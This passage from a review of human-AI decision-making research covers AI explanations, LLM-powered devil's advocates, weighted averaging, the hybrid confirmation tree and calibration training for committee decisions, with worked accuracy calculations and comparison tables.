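| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When people saw the AI's own explanation, they followed its right answers more often and corrected more of its wrong ones. This was the only condition on these questions in which people beat the AI's score of 60%. A written explanation of a written argument is relatively easy to check, and a flaw in it may point to the right answer. Describing a visual pattern in words helps less. On the visual puzzles, people who read the AI's explanations corrected only 16% of its errors, the lowest share of any condition, though this difference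 was not quite significant.

The probabilities helped little on the law school questions because the model, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers too. The participants were all university students, and the researchers had picked difficult questions. Each participant worked alone, so the experiment can't show how a committee would use such explanations.

### Arguing against the machine

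People often play devil's advocate badly because they don't believe what they are saying and may fear annoying their colleagues. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They had found in 2023 that groups accepted a model's wrong predictions more often than individuals did.

The 350 participants formed 120 groups that predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member answered privately, then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case by text, the members answered again, and the majority's answer became the group's. The advocate argued against RiskComp in some groups and against the members' initial majority in others. It either posted three short challenges at the start of the discussion or took part throughout.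 A fifth set of groups had no advocate.

Only the advocate that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence because p was 0.047 and the trial tested four advocates. This advocate did not significantly change how often groups followed RiskComp, either when it was right or when it was wrong, so the source of the gain is unclear. Advocates that argued against the majority had no significant effect.

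The groups that improved also wrote about 200 more words per discussion than groups without an advocate. They rated their own performance lowest of all the groups and found their teammates' information less precise and less useful. Some participants got tired of the advocate repeating itself.

A devil's advocate that always attacks the model's answer can't tell right advice from wrong. RiskComp was right on only about 56% of the cases in the pool, so doubting it did little harm. If a model is right 90% of the time, the same advocate will argue for the wrong answer 90% of the time. With a calibrated model, it might be better to use the advocate only when the model's confidence is about 60%, or when a group member knows a fact the model lacks, but Chiang and colleagues did not test this.

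Later studies of AI devil's advocates have mostly measured how group members feel. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", whose pay seemed to depend partly on the seniors' opinion. An AI posted a counterargument about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction rose from 5.1 to 5.6 for the process and from 5.3 to 5.9 for the outcome. The study did not score the decisions as right or wrong.

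Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, ran a larger version with 96 people in 24 groups. In one condition, juniors could also send objections privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study suggests caution about using a machine to relay a colleague's dissent, because the group may discount an objection that a person holds. Neither study gave the groups a model's recommendation to accept or reject.

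Debate is a more formal version of the same idea. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AIs had to defend an assigned statement to a judge and were not allowed to concede. Human judges corrected their judgments, but weaker AI judges did not. Facilitating group discussion has had mixed results. It improved decisions in Córdova and colleagues' hidden-profile task, but *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found no significant gain among 879 people dividing charity budgets.

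### Averages with fixed and changing weights

A rule that always gives the model the same weight, as in the Delphi example, does not account for people knowing more about some cases than others.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm a fixed weight, whether or not they had valuable information of their own, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

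Suppose the error variance of the building department's model is always 1, while an official's is 0.25 after a site visit and 4 without one. Suppose also that the errors are independent and officials visit half the sites. The best weights on the model are then 0.2 for visited sites and 0.8 for the others, which give an average error variance of 0.5. The best single weight is 0.68, and it gives an average error variance of 0.68, about a third higher. A department's formula should therefore have at least two weights, and the site-visit box suggested earlier could show which one applies.

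Cohen and colleagues applied a comparable rule to their visual puzzles. It took the AI's answer when the AI's probability for its first choice was far enough above that for its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated the 69.5% afterwards from the same people's answers, so it is a benchmark, not a trial result. The rule did better because it followed the AI's right answers 95% of the time, though it corrected slightly fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people did.

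### The hybrid confirmation tree

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for yes-or-no decisions that needs no past data. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This "hybrid confirmation tree" gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and one AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

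If a person is right with probability p_H, the AI with probability p_AI, and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H.

A second person can decide the cases where the first person and the AI disagree. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final decision is right 82.6% of the time. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. They disagree in 38%, and the second person sides with the right one in 70% of those, which adds 26.6 percentage points.

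Errors are rarely independent, because some cases mislead both the person and the AI. Suppose a person is right 30% of the time and the AI 40% in a fifth of the cases, while in the rest they are right 80% and 90% of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 70% and 80%, but their errors now have a correlation of about 0.2. The table compares independent errors with these correlated ones. For the person who receives advice, it uses rates from Berger and colleagues, who found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong.

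| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| One person who receives the AI's advice | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Even this modest overlap puts the tree slightly behind the AI alone, though it is still nearly 5 points better than a person who receives advice. With people at 70% accuracy and independent errors, the tree also does worse than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 84%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, makes a more limited comparison with human majority votes. It found that the tree was at least as good, with less human work, as long as the AI was as accurate as the people, even when their errors overlapped.

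Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing data sets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. They used answers people had given without AI to work out what the tree would have decided with every possible pair of people. The tree beat people who received the AI's advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points in each and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI also explained its answers, the tree was clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all from a task on fake hotel reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers.

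The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where it was right, about twice the rate at which advised people adopted right advice. But they also sided with it in 53% of disputes where it was wrong, compared with 20% for advised people. Signal detection theory measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong by converting both rates to scores on a bell curve and subtracting the second from the first, so zero means no ability. The scores calculated from these averages are nearly the same, 0.48 for the tree and 0.43 for advised people. The tree did better mainly because it adopted the AI's answer more often, and the AI was right 77% of the time.

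Nobody in these data sets used the decision tree. The second person, for example, didn't know that there was a dispute or that one side was a machine. In Stockholm, where radiologists knew who had flagged an exam, they recalled far fewer women when it was the AI than when it was a colleague. In the London study, arbitration of disputes removed most of the AI's lead in detecting cancers. A department that adopts the tree should probably hide from the second person which answer came from the AI, or even that anyone disagreed.

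The tree also leaves out discussion. In the hidden profile about two building firms, every official favours Firm B, while an AI with all ten facts recommends Firm A. The first official disagrees with the AI, the second sides with the first, and the tree leads to the wrong firm, as a vote would. The tree works best when each person can see enough of the case to judge it alone, as in reading an X-ray.

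A committee must also settle who is accountable for the answers. At least one person supports every final answer, but the first person can be outvoted by the AI and a colleague they have never met. Both people still judge cases without help, which may preserve their skills. The choice of tie-breaker also affects accuracy. Replacing AI advice with the tree raised the accuracy of the weakest third of people by 8 points on average, and by 17 when the second person, who breaks ties, came from the strongest third. A busy senior official might therefore see only the disputed cases, which were 22% to 49% of the total in these data sets.

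### Training people to know when they are right

If officials knew how often they are right at each level of confidence, they would know better when to hold out against a model. A short run of feedback on outcomes may teach them very little about this. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed 159 participants 20 clips and told them after each one what the contestant had really done. These participants' predictions were no more accurate than those of people who were never told. Participants' estimates of how many predictions they had got right were unrelated to the actual number. Training can lower such people's confidence to the right average, but if they have no sense of which answers are good, it can't make them more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

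Quick training is also difficult because a small number of outcomes gives an imprecise estimate of someone's accuracy. Ten outcomes can be enough to show that someone is overconfident, but for an official who is right 70% of the time, an estimate based on twenty outcomes has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes about 80 outcomes. To train officials quickly, a department that judges twenty schools a year would need to use past projects whose outcomes it already knows.

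Practice cases can also mislead people about a model's accuracy. Chiang and colleagues gave their participants eight practice cases with the true outcomes, and the model, RiskComp, was right on six. None of those cases involved a Black defendant with few earlier offences, because the researchers had deliberately left such defendants out of the model's training data. In the real task, such defendants made up a quarter of the cases, and RiskComp was right about only 37.5% of them. The accuracy participants saw in practice therefore did not hold for the cases that most needed checking.

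The blood cell experiment described earlier improved novices' calibration, at least within one session. For groups, the closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that outcome feedback made both groups and individuals discount advice more. No study here trained committee members in calibration and then checked how they treated a model's forecasts.

### What each design offers and costs

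| Design | Failure it targets | Evidence in individuals | Evidence in groups | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice before any judgment | Ignoring good advice | Early flags raised reliance and accuracy | Teams adopted it more, and did worse if the algorithm was poor | Less joint reasoning, perhaps less skill over time |
| Judgment before advice | Accepting wrong advice | Physicians discriminated better; veterinary radiologists only agreed less | A few groups that decided first gave up fewer right answers but kept more wrong ones | Time, frustration and more discounting |
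| AI's own explanation | Being unable to check an answer | Large gain on verbal logic, none on visual puzzles | Not tested here | Reading time, and confidence without accuracy |
| Devil's advocate against the AI | Accepting advice without examining it | Human judges corrected themselves through debate, a related format | One small gain in accuracy; later tests measured satisfaction | Longer discussions and a lower opinion of teammates |
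| Average with set weights | Discounting by the members | People who used one constant weight made larger errors | Calculations only | Records of accuracy, and someone to answer for the weight |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | Rejecting right advice | Beat advised people in ten data sets, by calculation | No test with a panel that talks | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and divided responsibility |
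| Calibration training | Misjudging one's own accuracy | One gain within a single session; 20 outcomes did not improve accuracy | Outcome feedback increased discounting | Many past cases with known outcomes |
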